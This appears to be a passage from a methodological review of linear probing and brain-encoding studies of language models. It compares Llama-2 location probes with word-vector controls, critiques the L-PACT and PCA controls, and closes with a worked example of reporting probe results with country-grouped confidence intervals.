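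The last row shows that a high score requires little geographic detail. A predictor that uses only the country, and places everything at that country's average position, beats Llama-2. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlate with true latitude at 0.35 and with longitude at 0.23, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the true country removes all variation within countries, yet raises $R^2$ from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Most of the network's advantage over word vectors therefore comes from putting places in the right country.

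Part of that advantage may come from identifying which place a name refers to. Barenholtz tested this with vectors for Wikipedia articles, which are also static but each belong to one identified place or person. On the places that have such a vector, the article vectors scored 0.79 for both coordinates, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2. The gap was 0.11, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 to 0.24. For year of death, the article vectors scored 0.80 and Llama-2 scored 0.82, and the interval for the difference included zero. The comparison favours the article vectors, because they are matched to the correct identity of each item and come from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. But it shows that fixed associations can hold this much information about place and time.

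The gap between the article vectors and Llama-2 is larger than $R^2$ suggests. The vectors' median error is 2,448 km, against 758 km for Llama-2. Another test suggests that Llama-2's activations contain more information about location than just the country. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that was linearly predictable from the country and trained a new probe on what remained. Its $R^2$ was about zero overall, but within countries its predictions correlated with latitude at 0.55 and longitude at 0.53.

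These results weaken Gurnee and Tegmark's inference that their scores are evidence of a model of the world rather than superficial statistics, since much of what they decoded is available from statistics alone. The layout could still be in the network rather than invented by the probe. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the fact that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the time between them. They prove that such regularities give word vectors an orderly geometry, and find the predicted geometry in large language models too. If they are right, a network can acquire a real map from the statistics of text, and the contrast between statistics and a model of the world is less sharp than either side's argument requires.

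### Holding out whole countries and continents

A random split tests the probe on new places in countries it was trained on, so it could score well even if the activations only marked which country each place is in. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left one country at a time out of the training data. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predictions fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did. This error is 0 at best and 0.5 by chance. For Llama-2-7B, it rose from 0.071 with a random split to 0.170 with countries left out. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark read this as weak evidence that the activations hold a layout of their own, which the probe learns to convert into coordinates. They add that markers for larger regions could produce the same result.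 For historical figures, leaving out whole centuries hardly changed the error, which went from 0.129 to 0.133.

When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every set of features had a negative $R^2$. Llama-2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and GloVe scored −0.52 and −0.89. With long periods of history left out, Llama-2 scored 0.19 and GloVe scored −0.11.

The negative values make the probe look worse than it is, because they compare it with the mean of all the held-out coordinates, which cannot be calculated from the four continents used for training. Based on rough average longitudes for the five continents, a predictor that ignored the activations and always gave the mean of the other four would score about −0.7. Compared with that baseline, Llama-2's activations helped slightly with longitude, and GloVe's vectors made the predictions worse.

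This failure rules out a single linear axis for longitude that works across all continents. The network could still have a separate map of each continent, or a map that curves around the globe, because a linear probe could not extend either kind of map to a continent missing from its training data. The failure is therefore much weaker evidence than success would have been.

### Requiring a network to beat every control

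Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a much stricter standard with a framework called L-PACT. It used ridge regression to predict brain recordings from the activations of six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. A model first had to beat both a nuisance baseline and the best of eight other controls. It then had to pass three more tests:

- Its pattern of scores across recording sites had to resemble the brain's own.
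- Removing a particular kind of information, such as how surprising a word is, had to harm the matching predictions most.
- Its scores had to reach a set fraction of the agreement between brain recordings.

No language-model result passed any of the four tests, and all 146 final comparisons were recorded as explained by controls. The strongest controls were most often the model's own activations shifted in time, random features with the same number of dimensions, random features that varied as slowly as the real ones, and activations with the wrong layer label.

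A wholly negative result could mean that the tests cannot detect anything, so Jia ran positive controls. In one of the three datasets, brain patterns from one session matched those from another better than shuffled patterns did in 744 of 864 comparisons. Brain signals also tracked word onsets and speech loudness in some of the data. An artificial signal planted in simulated recordings passed all four tests.

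The positive controls show that the recordings contain usable signal, but they don't show that L-PACT would detect a language model's contribution. Only the planted signal passed every test, and the regression predicted it with a score of 0.99, far higher than real encoding scores. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the prediction test had a positive correlation between predicted and recorded activity. In most cases, then, there was no apparent success for the controls to explain, which points to weak data or a weak regression as much as to a flaw in brain scores.

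Taking the best of eight controls also biases the comparison against the network. If eight controls have the same true score and independent errors, the highest measured score will be about 1.4 standard errors above that true score on average. The network's true score must therefore be higher than theirs by the same amount to match it on average. Some controls, such as the activations labelled with the wrong layer, also retain information about language, so scoring below them is weak evidence about whether the recordings reflect language.

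Requiring a network to pass every test also makes false negatives more likely. The final rule multiplies six yes-or-no conditions, so a network that fails one fails overall. If a network truly met all six, and each test independently detected this 80 per cent of the time, the network would pass 26 per cent of the time. Jia acknowledges that the controls can absorb genuine language-related variance and that the rule can turn partial evidence into a negative verdict. A fail is therefore hard to interpret, even though a pass is convincing.

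*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) came to the opposite conclusion, that high dimensionality had not produced its scores. The study used 19 language models to predict fMRI responses to 243 sentences, and the scores persisted after a reduction to 50 principal components.

However, the method section describes reducing the brain data, from about 200,000 dimensions, and not the activations. Ridge regression with a shared penalty treats each target separately. If the columns of $P$ define the 50 components, the fitted values for the reduced data are

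$$H(YP) = (HY)P,$$

which are the old fitted values combined in the same way. The matrix $H$ is unchanged, and so are the effective degrees of freedom. The regression still had between 768 and 4,096 activations to fit about 194 training sentences. To test whether the width of the networks mattered, Parra would have had to reduce the activations.

Another of Parra's controls does address width. Three networks trained on protein sequences, with 640 to 1,280 units per layer, scored 0.03 or less, while the weakest network trained on text scored 0.23. The text-trained activations evidently carry information about the sentences that the protein networks' activations lack, though it may be only their topic. Parra describes five ordinary 80/20 splits with no grouping by passage, so sentences from one passage could appear in both the training and test sets. With such splits on these same sentences,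 features that only identified the passage outscored GPT2-XL. Protein models have a vocabulary of amino acids and may not distinguish topics, so they could not have benefited from this leak in the same way.

### What to report

Suppose a researcher predicts latitude from a network's activations and, as a control, from static word vectors. The test set has 200 places in each of ten countries. The mean squared error, as a share of the target's variance, is 0.20 for the network and 0.30 for the word vectors, so the $R^2$ values are 0.80 and 0.70. By country, the control's error minus the network's is

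$$0.05,\ 0.10,\ 0.02,\ 0.15,\ -0.05,\ 0.12,\ 0.08,\ 0.20,\ -0.02,\ 0.35.$$

The average, 0.10, is the difference in $R^2$. The standard deviation is 0.116, so the standard error is $0.116/\sqrt{10}=0.037$. With only ten countries, a 95 per cent interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way, from 0.02 to 0.18. If the researcher had treated all 2,000 places as independent and their differences had a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval would have run from 0.08 to 0.12, which is far too narrow because places in one country tend to share their errors.

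The results might then look like this:

| Features | Held-out $R^2$ | Effective degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 4,096 activations | 0.80 | 410 |
| Word vectors, 300 dimensions | 0.70 | 240 |
| Network, 300 components | 0.79 | 265 |
| Difference between the first two rows | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.18) | – |

The network's mapping had more degrees of freedom, so it was more flexible, but this explains little of the network's lead. In the third row, the two mappings are about equally flexible and the network keeps nearly all of its lead. It also helps to list the difference for each country, because one country contributes 0.35 of the total of 1.00, and without it the average difference falls to 0.07.

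This interval treats both fitted mappings as fixed, so it leaves out the variation that a different training set would bring. Braun (2026) shows in *Excess Separability* that this omission can matter, using probes to test whether a language model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. In simulations with no effect to detect, resampling the items with the probe held fixed gave false alarms up to 9 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when the probe was refitted on shuffled labels.

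The control's score is also an estimate. Braun subtracted a baseline for superficial differences between the two sets of questions, then re-estimated it with different random splits. The baseline varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the shuffled results it was supposed to correct. Including this variation raised the study's one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

In the latitude example, the researcher could include both sources of variation by resampling countries and refitting the network and the control each time. A resampled set can contain the same country more than once, so all copies of a country must stay on the same side of every split.
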